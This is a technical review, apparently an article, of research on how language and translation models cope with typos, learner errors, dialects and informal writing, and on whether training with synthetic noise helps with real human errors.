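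Prompt wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These are upper limits for the edits tested, because each prompt was run only once and any randomness in the output counts as sensitivity to wording. Harsher edits would raise the figures. The share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to models having nearly exhausted what these tests can measure, but guessing may better explain the result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

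### Tasks, languages and model size

MulTypo, the keyboard-based typo generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, supports a wider comparison at lower error rates. The study covers 18 open models, twelve languages and five tasks, with one, four or seven typos for every ten words. The typos went only into the test items, and the instructions stayed clean. Numbers stayed intact as well, so that a slip could not change a sum. At the lowest rate, the instruction-tuned models lost these shares of their clean scores, averaged over tasks and languages:

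| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Scores mostly fell less for larger models, although Qwen3 shows no such trend. The study also reports that scores fell most on tasks that require reasoning or generating text. The Qwen models' scores on mathematics problems fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate, but a 10% typo rate hardly changed their scores on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

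Guessing explains part of that contrast. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 55.83% on language inference with 10% typos and 43.20% with 70%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by more than half. On the mathematics problems, where guessing almost never works, its score fell from 53.80% to 38.80%, a relative drop of 28%.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) most closely matches the situation of a developer who fine-tunes on clean data. The researchers fine-tuned nine models on clean examples of each of three tasks, then tested them on noisy ones. For two of the tasks, they took the typos from Wikipedia's edit history. Across tasks and languages, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points, with typos in roughly a tenth of the words. They lost the most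 on language inference. In English, the largest model, mT5 with 13 billion parameters, fell from 91.28% to 86.03% on that task, and the smallest, mBERT, fell from 82.55% to 71.94%. On the simple task of sorting requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, the average loss was below one point. Larger models were not always more robust, since BLOOM, with 7 billion parameters, lost more than much smaller models. All nine models are old.

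The studies also disagree about which languages are most affected. At MulTypo's lowest typo rate, English was among the most robust languages. Gemma's English score rose by 2%, while its scores in Bengali and Russian fell by 10.6% and 11.9%. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found the largest losses in English, which they attribute to the number and type of errors they inserted. In the language-inference test, they put typos into 14% of the English words but only 9% of the Hindi ones.

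### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

A developer could choose the model with the highest score on clean text if better models were reliably more robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on working out what a user wants, a task voice assistants perform constantly. For example, "Set an alarm for 7am" belongs to the category for setting alarms. The robustness test used 500 requests with 60 possible categories and focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean text.

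Removing punctuation made almost no difference, and swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Changing everything to lower case had no effect on any model's score, as one would expect if the requests were already in lower case. Typos lowered scores the most, but the effect varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.9, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 25.9. The last figure may partly reflect the test's limit of 20 output tokens, which a smaller model from the same DeepSeek series used up before reaching an answer.

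Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos. Their main example is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest clean score but fell 11.7 points with typos, from 71.8% to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell 1.3 points, from 62.4% to 61.1%, so it answered only about five more of the 500 questions correctly than Qwen2-7B-Instruct when both were given typos. The two models are practically equal for a user who makes many typos, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct is better for everyone else. Their conclusion also rests on a single random set of typos, and a different set could reorder models this close together.

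### Several kinds of variation at once

Real messages often vary in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models the same prompts in clean English, in imitated second-language English, with typos, and with both changes together. The combination usually lowered scores more than either change alone. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the combined drop was about equal to the sum of the separate drops, or smaller. For example, if second-language phrasing lowered a score by 3 points and typos lowered it by 5, the two together would lower it by about 8 or less. On open-ended tasks, the results varied more with the model and the scoring method.

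Other combinations can reduce accuracy far more. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell by up to about 45%, and the order of the two edits affected the result. But quotation marks around the prompt alone lowered this model's score by 16 points on average across the six benchmarks, so its results on the worst pairs are weak evidence of how it would handle the errors that people typically combine.

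Misreading patients' messages could have serious consequences, and these messages may mix misspellings with vague or informal descriptions of symptoms. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a benchmark of noisy patient narratives, notes that language models handle typos better than earlier systems did but still need careful prompts and added medical knowledge to deal with patients' writing. It attributes the models' understanding of everyday medical language to the forums and question-and-answer sites in their pretraining data.

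### Where the robustness comes from

The same explanation could apply to typos, which also occur in web text. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) offers some support for this. Kodavali and Singh tested twelve older open models on exam questions with typos in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. Phi-3.5-mini had the largest drop on MMLU, 10.6%, and they suspect the cause is its pretraining data, which was largely synthetic text and filtered web pages. However, the later Phi-4-mini lost 5.97 points under Brittlebench's worst word-level edits on three benchmarks, within the range of 5.01 to 7.97 for the Qwen and Llama models.

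Model size and the number of languages covered do not fully explain the differences in robustness. Peters and Martins compared two multilingual translation models of similar size. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the full-sized one, while M2M, with 1.2 billion, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Tokenization alone does not explain the improvement since OPUS either. Keyboard errors raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 also received badly fragmented text but could still translate it. Models from different developers differ in data, architecture and training method, and none of these benchmarks varies one while holding the others fixed.

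Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is a closer test of whether tuning on clean instructions makes models fragile, because the two share an architecture, a tokenizer and their pretraining. If it does, the tuned versions should lose more. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that in many cases they lost at least as many points as their base models. Gemma's tuned models, for instance, fell from about 48% to 33% on mathematics problems at a typo rate of 40%. But tuned models generally start from higher scores, so their relative drop may be smaller even where they lose more points. Kodavali and Singh found tuned models more robust than base models, but they tested changes to what the instructions asked for, such as four responses instead of two, rather than typos. And without a comparison model tuned on noisy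 instructions, even a clear loss of robustness after tuning would not show that the lack of noise in the instructions had caused it.

The MulTypo experiments let models learn from noise on a small scale, by including up to five worked examples in the prompt. The examples had typos at the same rate as the question, and their answers were correct. The Gemma and Qwen models scored higher with three examples than with none, but the gap between clean and noisy input stayed almost the same. Fine-tuning on thousands of such examples could still have an effect, because it changes the model's parameters, while examples in a prompt do not.

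## Studies comparing synthetic noise with the errors people make

Programs generated nearly all the typos in those benchmarks, so the results apply to real users only if the programs make roughly the same errors as people. To check this, researchers need to know both what someone typed and what they meant to type.

### Records of real errors

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a small change between versions often shows both an error and its correction. Other sources provide different errors, and each is incomplete.

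| Source | Who supplies the intended text | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | A later editor | Errors that nobody corrected, and casual writing |
| Learner essays | Annotators | Slips by fluent writers, and hurried messages |
| Text messages and social media | Annotators, if anyone | Requests and instructions |
| Chatbot logs | Usually nobody | People who would not share their conversations |

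Chatbot logs are the closest source to the input a fine-tuned model receives. The research institute Ai2 collected a million conversations for its WildChat dataset by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to keep the chats. People who already paid for access, or who had something private to ask, had less reason to take part.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) used real misspellings, but at an unrealistic rate and in unrealistic proportions and positions. The French errors came from Wikipedia edits, the Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers, and the German errors from a mixture of the two kinds of source. Belinkov and Bisk listed the wrong forms they found for each word, then replaced every word that had any with one chosen at random. This changed 40% to 51% of the words in their test sets,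 far more than people get wrong even in tweets. It also made a rare misspelling as likely as a common one and ignored the sentence around the word.

### What people get wrong

Belinkov and Bisk compared these errors with the output of four simple programs, which swapped two neighbouring letters, shuffled the middle of a word, shuffled the whole word, or replaced one letter with that of an adjacent key. The researchers then sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand. Phonetic errors made up 34%, such as "Tud" for "Tut", which sounds the same. Another 32% were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the programs spelled by sound or left out letters, so they did not directly imitate about two thirds of the sample. The remaining errors included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and extra letters.

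With only 40 errors, the true share of phonetic errors in the German collection could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The collection also includes writing by language learners, who probably spell by sound more often than fluent typists do. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of the errors a German chatbot receives, but they show that the programs missed common kinds of error.

Adding random deletions would only partly solve the problem. "Erfaren" and "Hausschue" (for "Hausschuhe"), two of the listed omissions, drop an "h" that German speakers do not pronounce. A program that deletes one letter of "erfahren" at random would pick the "h" one time in eight. Belinkov and Bisk conclude that good synthetic errors will probably require knowledge of a language's sounds and grammar.

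The types of error also depend on the language. Most of the corrections in the French Wikipedia collection concerned accents, homophones (different words that sound alike) and verb forms. The Czech essays contained errors of capitalization and inflection, confusions between consonants such as "z" and "s", and colloquial forms. A spelling checker could not undo much of this. Belinkov and Bisk ran the altered texts through Google's checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and translated the result with Google Translate. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

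| Source language | Clean text | With natural errors | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

For Czech, the checker often suggested many inflected forms, and choosing among them requires knowledge of grammar. The very high error rate made the choice harder because it also corrupted the context that could have helped.

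### A generator that follows the keyboard

MulTypo tries to reproduce how typing goes wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* describes the procedure:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate to get the number of typos.
2. Pick a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. In "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", each nine-letter word has a 24% chance and each five-letter word an 18% chance. Skip one-letter words and anything that contains a number, in digits or in words.
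3. Pick the type of edit. Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting one has a probability of 15.25%.
4. Pick a position. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with an even rise in between. In "furiously", the last letter has a 17% chance and the second an 8% chance.
5. Make the edit. Replacements and insertions use the key directly to the left or right on that language's keyboard. Swaps are allowed only between letters that belong to different hands, because such errors often happen when the hands get out of step.
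6. If the edit is invalid or changes nothing, try another type. Otherwise halve the word's weight, so that typos spread out, and repeat until there are enough.

Earlier research on typing supports most of these choices. For example, it found that long words attract more typos and that errors in the first letter are rare. But the rules still exclude many of the German errors above. MulTypo cannot produce "Tud" for "Tut", because "d" is not next to "t" on the keyboard, or "zieht" for "sieht", because it never changes the first letter. It also cannot produce two of the four letter swaps that Belinkov and Bisk list, "Eltren" for "Eltern" and "nichst" for "nichts", because the swapped letters are typed with the same hand. The rule that protects numbers is also broader than necessary. Applied as described, it would spare "money", which contains "one", and "often", which contains "ten".

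To test whether MulTypo's typos look human, the researchers asked at least 15 people per language to judge sentences as natural or unnatural. Each person saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a naive generator, which made the same four types of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the naive ones. In Arabic, MulTypo had no advantage (6.00 against 6.60, not a significant difference). According to the paper's text, the test covered seven languages and MulTypo did better in six, but the paper's table lists twelve languages, with a significant advantage in eleven. Some of the results are less reliable because the judges did not know the language well. For Georgian, nine of the fifteen had only a basic knowledge of it.

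The test included no sentences with human errors, so it can rank the two generators but not measure how close either comes to real typing. A third of the English MulTypo sentences still looked unnatural. This may be weak evidence against the method, because a third of the sentences had seven typos for every ten words, which would look odd even if a person had typed them.

### Whether realistic typos do less harm

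A generator could also be realistic in a more practical sense, by lowering a model's scores about as much as real errors do. The MulTypo study tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in English, German, French and Hindi. These are its average scores over five tasks:

| Typo rate | Naive typos | Errors from Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.8 | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| 40% | 40.3 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
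| 70% | 32.7 | 32.2 | 41.0 |

The model performed better on MulTypo's typos than on naive ones, so a benchmark that uses naive typos can overstate the harm from keyboard slips. The study suggests that the models' pretraining data already contained similar slips. But the errors from Wikipedia hurt performance more than MulTypo's typos did in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and about as much as the naive typos overall. Judged against these errors, MulTypo understates the harm from real errors. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so part of their harm doesn't come from spelling.

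The largest gap was in mathematics, where the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo at the highest rate, 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with naive typos. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, and if the other two methods do not, they may have changed some of the problems.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested whether synthetic typos do less harm when they follow the keyboard layout. They replaced letters in the same share of words, either with a neighbouring key or with a random letter, and tested five instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. Neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 3.07 points and random letters by 3.61. The difference is statistically significant but small, so choosing plausible keys only slightly reduces how much synthetic noise overstates the harm from people's errors.

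How errors cluster matters more than how many words they affect. Making three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit in each of 50%. A reader can usually work out a word with one wrong letter but may not be able to when three are wrong. A noise generator therefore has to match both the overall rate of human errors and how often people make several in the same word.

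### What keyboard noise leaves out

People choose abbreviations and slang deliberately, and these often replace whole words or phrases. Keyboard slips are unlikely to turn "I don't know" into "idk", for example. Schmidtová and colleagues partly imitated such writing, with separate programs for spelling by ear, simplified learner phrases and informal language. However, they chose the range of spelling-error rates by hand and assumed that "lazy" users combine informal phrasing with misspellings. Nobody has shown that the resulting mixture matches what people post online or send to a chatbot.

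In French, users often leave out apostrophes and accents, writing "jai" for "j'ai" and "ecole" for "école". Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on these omissions and on typos based on the French keyboard layout. At the higher of two intensities, about 5% of words lost an apostrophe, about 10% lost their accents, or about 10% gained a typo. Averaged over the three kinds of change, the models lost 0.63 to 1.79 points of accuracy. Keyboard typos did the most harm to every model, lowering accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points.

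The errors that French editors correct most often are therefore not the ones that hurt these models most. A test that uses only synthetic keyboard typos could overstate the harm from errors in typical French writing. However, Yu and colleagues excluded missing accents known to create a different word, such as "sur" ("on") for "sûr" ("sure"). These are the most likely to mislead a model, so real accent omissions may do more harm than the test suggests.

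Japanese adds a step between the keyboard and the text. Users commonly type a word's sound in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters. A slip in one letter can change the whole output. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation") produces a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, put five kinds of error into 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models, which averaged 60.9% on the originals:

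| Error | Example | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped before conversion | "sanak" for "sanka" | −4.7 points |
| Letter replaced before conversion | "nosetu" for "noseru" | −6.7 points |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "oxidation" for "participation" (both "sanka") | −0.4 points |
| English typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" partly converted to Japanese characters | 0.0 points |
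| Wide characters | "AI" in double-width letters | +0.1 points |

The models lost accuracy when a slip passed through the conversion and destroyed a word. They lost almost none from the errors most specific to Japanese input, but this may be partly because those errors had fewer places to occur. The homophone errors came from a fixed list of words, and the last two kinds affect only Latin letters and digits. The study's slips are also less realistic than its conversion step, because the program replaced a consonant with any other consonant. It could turn "tango" into "hango", although "t" and "h" are not neighbours on the keyboard.

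Hu and colleagues simulated dictated requests by having a language model rewrite written questions as speech or as the tidied output of dictation software. On arithmetic and programming, the spoken versions lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did, while on multiple-choice questions there was no clear difference. Deleting fillers such as "um" from the spoken versions did not help, which suggests that the rephrasing caused the drop. Because a language model wrote the "speech", these results are a reason to study real transcripts but do not measure how much real transcripts would lower scores.

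### How often people make errors

Nobody seems to have published a count of misspelled words per hundred in real chatbot logs. The closest figure comes from *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which ran a grammar checker over the user messages in 1,000 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. It reports an error rate of 9.17 for real users but does not define the unit, so the figure cannot be read as 9.17% of words. The sample includes only conversations in which someone worked on a single task for at least four turns, which leaves out quick questions.

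The same study compared these users with language models instructed to play users. Most of the simulated users had much lower error rates, around 2 or 3, but one version of GPT-5.2 reached 9.91 and a model trained on real chats reached 10.77. The checker counts everything it flags equally, so users with similar error rates may make different kinds of errors.

*PromptSet* (2024) ran a spelling checker over a large collection of prompts that programmers had written into their software. After discarding capitalized words and words with underscores, it had 16,989 possible errors. Two people checked 200 of them by hand and found that 33% to 40% were real, which implies a typo in roughly one prompt in eight. Programmers can revise such prompts before release, so the rate may be higher in messages that people type once and send.

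If only about one real prompt in eight contains a typo, a program that adds typos to every prompt produces unrealistic training data, however human each typo looks. Typos also do less harm at low rates. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, well above the rates that Peters and Martins reported for Reddit posts (2%) and tweets (7%). Some users may make far more errors than these averages, but there are no chatbot data on how many.

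### The same problem with wrong labels

Research on label noise has found a similar gap between random and realistic errors. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to sort news stories into four topics. When they replaced 70% of the training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10%. They also used labels assigned by simple rules, such as marking a text as "Africa" if it names an African country. On news in Hausa, where about half of these labels were wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35%.

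Models withstand random label errors more easily because the errors are spread across the wrong labels. With four topics and 70% noise, a story still has a 30% chance of its correct label and only a 23% chance of each wrong one. Labeling rules make the same mistake on similar texts, so a model can learn the mistake as part of the task. Zhu and colleagues found that BERT's training losses separated correct labels from random wrong ones well, but did so much less well when the labels came from rules.

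The comparison is not entirely fair because the four-topic dataset had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa dataset had 2,045. *AlleNoise* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing real and synthetic label noise on the same data. Established methods for handling wrong labels worked very well on the synthetic noise but failed on the real noise.

Random labels can also be harmful, as the small Qwen2 model described earlier shows. BERT's accuracy also fell sharply unless Zhu and colleagues stopped training before it began to memorize the wrong labels. Choosing when to stop is harder when the errors depend on the text. Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, found that models fit such errors quickly and that the choice requires at least a small set of correctly labelled examples.

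Label noise is only partly analogous to typos, because a model should ignore a wrong label but work out what a misspelled word means. Regular errors in labels are harmful because the model learns them. Learning regular errors in inputs could help, provided that the training data contain them. Randomly generated typos lack these regularities, so good results on them, as with random labels, are weak evidence of robustness to the errors people make.

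## Experiments that train on synthetic noise and test on real errors

The most direct test of noise training is to train a model on generated errors and test it on errors that people made. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used small translation models or BERT, and two of the earliest led to opposite conclusions.

### An early disagreement

Belinkov and Bisk trained small translation networks that build the vector for each word from its letters. They altered the training text with one kind of noise, or with a kind picked at random for each sentence, and kept the correct English translations. Full shuffling and keyboard typos affected practically every word, swaps affected words of at least four letters, and natural errors replaced 37% of the German words. The researchers scored the results with BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human translation, which runs from 0 to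 100. These are the scores for German to English:

| Noise in the training text | Clean test | Test with natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 14.02 |
| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 13.37 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 13.88 |
| Fully shuffled words | 33.65 | 14.47 |
| Shuffled words and keyboard typos | 32.03 | 15.59 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 34.59 |
| Shuffled words, keyboard typos and natural errors | 31.29 | 31.60 |

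Training on synthetic noise raised the score on natural errors by at most 1.57 points, but it did prepare the models for noise of the same kind. The model trained on words with shuffled letters scored 33.44 on swapped letters, a milder form of shuffling, but only 3.00 on keyboard typos.

The 34.59 in the table overstates how much a model can learn from natural errors. The training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings, which covers only 1,344 German words, so the model could memorize many of them. The model also lost nine points on clean text, probably because words with a listed misspelling never appeared correctly spelled in its training data.

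Karpukhin and colleagues took the same benchmark of translated talks and similar collections of real misspellings, but changed the training noise. Their program left 60% of the words alone. It deleted a letter in 10%, inserted one in 10%, replaced one in 10% and swapped two neighbours in the remaining 10%. It also drew new errors each time the model went through the data. The real misspellings went only into the test sentences:

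| German words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |

At the highest rate, with 39% of words misspelled, the clean-trained model lost 21.71 points, and noise training recovered 10.85 of them, about half. This is good evidence that training on random typos can help a model handle human ones, but weaker evidence that the training is worthwhile, because hardly anyone misspells that many words. At 2.4%, close to the rate Peters and Martins reported for Reddit posts, German gained less on misspelled text than it lost on clean text. At similarly low rates, French gained 1.15 points on misspelled text and Czech lost 0.12.

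### Why the two results differ

None of Belinkov and Bisk's programs deleted or inserted letters. To find out whether this mattered, Karpukhin and colleagues trained on each type of noise alone and then on the mixture with one type left out. They tested on German with the most misspellings, where clean training gives 12.49 and the full mixture 23.34:

| Type of noise | Only this type | The other three types |
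|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletions, the mixture beats clean training by only 2.47 points, close to the 1.57 points that Belinkov and Bisk gained. Omissions are common among real German errors, and random deletion helped even though it seldom removes the letters that people leave out. A generator can therefore be useful without reproducing the exact misspellings.

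Karpukhin and colleagues also suspect a more mechanical reason. Their model reads a word through filters that respond to letters at fixed distances apart. Deletions and insertions change those distances, so training on them makes the filters more robust to letters in unexpected places. If this is the main reason, the ranking of noise types may not hold for language models that read tokens, because a wrong letter can break up a word in those models as much as a missing one can.

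The ablation does not test other differences between the papers. Belinkov and Bisk altered every word they could, kept their noisy training sets fixed throughout training, and used an older network. The amount of noise also varied within the ablation, from 10% of words altered with a single type to 40% with the full mixture. This may partly explain why substitutions did slight harm when used alone, yet leaving them out of the mixture lowered the score by 3.11 points.

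### Posts from Reddit

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on Reddit posts, with no errors added. Noise training had effectively no effect, moving the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They call this finding preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise. But noise training can recover only the translation quality lost to typos, and the posts are hard to translate mainly for other reasons, such as new names, English words in French sentences, emoticons and loose grammar. Many of the unusual spellings, such as "catho" for "catholique", are also ones that random edits would not produce.

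A fuller imitation of Reddit did no better. Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, added spelling errors, grammar errors, swear words and emoticons to 100,000 sentences from the European Parliament, at rates based on an analysis of real posts. Fine-tuning on these sentences lowered the French-to-English score on Reddit from 14.42 to 13.53, perhaps partly because the program added noise to the English translations as well as the French originals.

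They had more success when a model learned the style from examples. They translated clean French sentences into English and back, using models trained partly on Reddit posts, and then fine-tuned on the resulting informal French. That raised the score to 20.49. This method still relied on real data, since the models that produced the informal French had learned from about 18,000 real posts with translations. Fine-tuning directly on those posts gave 23.74. The hand-made noise helped somewhat as a first step. Fine-tuning on it and then on the real posts gave 25.05, compared with 24.10 when the first step used clean transcripts of talks.

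### Noise modelled on corrected writing

Corrected learner essays show which grammatical errors people make and how often, and a program can reproduce those frequencies. In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) counted errors in essays by students in Singapore. They then made six copies of each English training sentence, one clean, one with a missing letter, and one each with a wrong article, preposition, noun number and verb form. They tested on English sentences by real learners, which professional translators had translated into Spanish.

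The gain on the learners' sentences was modest, but its exact size is unclear because the paper gives 1.4 BLEU in its text and 0.6 in its table (26.2 to 26.8). In the same table, the model lost 0.8 points on corrected versions of the sentences. Including clean copies in the training data clearly helped on clean news text, where models trained only on sentences with errors lost 1.8 to 2.6 points and models also trained on the clean versions lost 0.1 to 0.5. Belinkov and Bisk trained without clean copies, which probably explains some of the accuracy their models lost on clean text.

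Real learner errors may make better training material than synthetic ones. In *Fine-Tuning MT systems for Robustness to Second-Language Speaker Variations*, Alam and Anastasopoulos (2020) fine-tuned a translation system on learners' uncorrected sentences. As targets, they used the original system's translations of the corrected versions. Scores rose by up to 3.1 BLEU across four target languages, and the fine-tuned system set a new record on Anastasopoulos and colleagues' Spanish test set.

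The most convincing translation result comes from Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*. Their program makes eight kinds of change, from missing accents and wrong capitals to altered word endings, punctuation and word order. It takes the probabilities from corrected texts by several groups of Czech writers, including school pupils, people in web discussions and second-language learners. They trained a Czech-to-English system on a mixture of clean and altered sentences, with the same number of training steps as the clean system. The test set was 2,223 error-ridden sentences from users of the translation site reverso.net, along with hand-corrected versions:

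| System | Sentences as users wrote them | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained with noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Clean system, with automatic correction of the input | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Here, people made the errors during ordinary use. Noise training improved performance more than four times as much as automatic correction did, and reduced performance on clean text by about as much. For tasks with less training data, such as finding names in a text, correcting the input first worked better than noise training, though Náplava and colleagues tested those tasks only on generated errors. They reason that a model with few examples has trouble learning the task and the errors together.

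They did not train a system on plain random typos, so the experiment can't show how much the realistic frequencies contributed. For Czech, training on random noise recovered only about a fifth of the loss in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment, while training on noise modelled on Czech writers recovered about half in this one. That favours realistic noise, but the two experiments also used different models, amounts of data and test errors.

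Newer translation models can become almost fully robust to grammatical errors, at least when the same program generates the training and test errors. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, fine-tuned four established systems on parliamentary debates with one error per sentence, and fine-tuned a control version of each on the clean sentences. Before fine-tuning, a wrong article lowered M2M100's score by 1.15 COMET points when translating into Spanish. The drop was still 0.99 points after fine-tuning on clean sentences, but only 0.03 after fine-tuning on sentences with errors. Training on errors did not reduce performance on clean text.

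Issam and colleagues also found that the part of the network that reads the source sentence first detects that a word is wrong and then moves its vector towards that of the correct form. Training on noise made the models rely more on the attention heads (components that draw information from other words) that contribute to this shift. A general mechanism for repairing words could also help with errors that people make, but testing that would require sentences written by real learners.

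### Dialogue systems

A dialogue system usually has to work out what the user wants (the intent) and which words fill in the details (the slots), such as the destination of a flight. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) fine-tuned BERT for both tasks on ATIS, a dataset of questions about air travel, and Snips, a dataset of commands to a voice assistant. They chose six kinds of variation that occur in live conversations with such systems. Trained annotators wrote four of the six test sets and programs made the other two, so the test sentences do not come from live conversations.

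The table shows how much training on noise raised scores on the varied sentences, averaged over the two datasets. The slot score is F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true slots it finds.

| Variation | Source of the test sentences | Intent accuracy | Slot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | A rule | +50.3 | +81.9 |
| Misspellings | Lists of human misspellings | +0.3 | +5.7 |
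| Abbreviations | Annotators | +1.9 | +11.4 |
| Other word forms ("booking" for "book") | Annotators | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Synonyms | Annotators | +16.6 | +2.6 |
| Paraphrases | Annotators | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Krone and colleagues report average gains of 11.5 points for intents and 17.3 for slots. About three quarters of each gain comes from words in capitals, where the training and test programs followed the same rule. BERT's tokenizer breaks these words into tiny pieces, so the model not trained on noise failed badly, and the fix was easy to learn. Excluding capitals, the average gains are 3.8 points for intents and 4.4 for slots.

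The misspellings are a better test of transfer because the training and test errors came from different sources. A program generated the training errors using the keyboard layout and error probabilities estimated from real data. The test errors came from public lists of human misspellings and affected 15% of the words. The slot score rose from 87.0 to 94.3 on ATIS and from 91.2 to 95.3 on Snips, and no score on the original sentences changed by more than 0.1 points. Intent accuracy had little room to improve, since misspellings had lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

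For abbreviations, noise training helped more when the synthetic noise covered more of the real examples. The program that generated the training noise used a list of common abbreviations and a rule for dropping vowels. Together these produced 74% of the abbreviations in the Snips test but only 40% of those in ATIS, many of which are travel terms, such as "tix" for "tickets". On Snips, noise training closed the gap in intent accuracy between the abbreviated and original sentences. On ATIS, it raised accuracy only from 86.5% to 88.9%, compared with 96.0% on the original sentences. That rise amounts to two or three more correct answers on 99 test sentences.

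Nearly all of the gain in intent accuracy from training on synonyms comes from ATIS, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 90.4%. The model trained on clean data had learned shortcuts, such as connecting "fare" with questions about prices, and failed when annotators used a different word. Replacing words with synonyms during training removed these shortcuts. Training on generated synonyms therefore helped with human wording, but the gain depended on an unusually repetitive dataset. On Snips, whose sentences are more varied, synonyms hardly affected the model even without this training.

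Krone and colleagues also continued BERT's pretraining on misspelled text before fine-tuning it on clean data. This raised the slot score on misspelled Snips sentences by 0.7 points, compared with 4.1 points when they added misspellings to the fine-tuning data.

### Dialects

Random typos seem a poor preparation for the regular patterns of dialect, but they can work well. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *BERTwich*, fine-tuned a German BERT model to sort requests into 18 intents. Each training set combined a clean copy of 10,000 standard German sentences with a second copy in which a program had deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters at random. The baseline had two clean copies. They tested the models on the same 300 requests in standard German and in two dialects that were absent from training:

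| Letters altered in the second copy | Standard German | South Tyrolean | Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 79.9% | 59.7% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 88.7% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| 40% | 98.2% | 95.0% | 87.9% |

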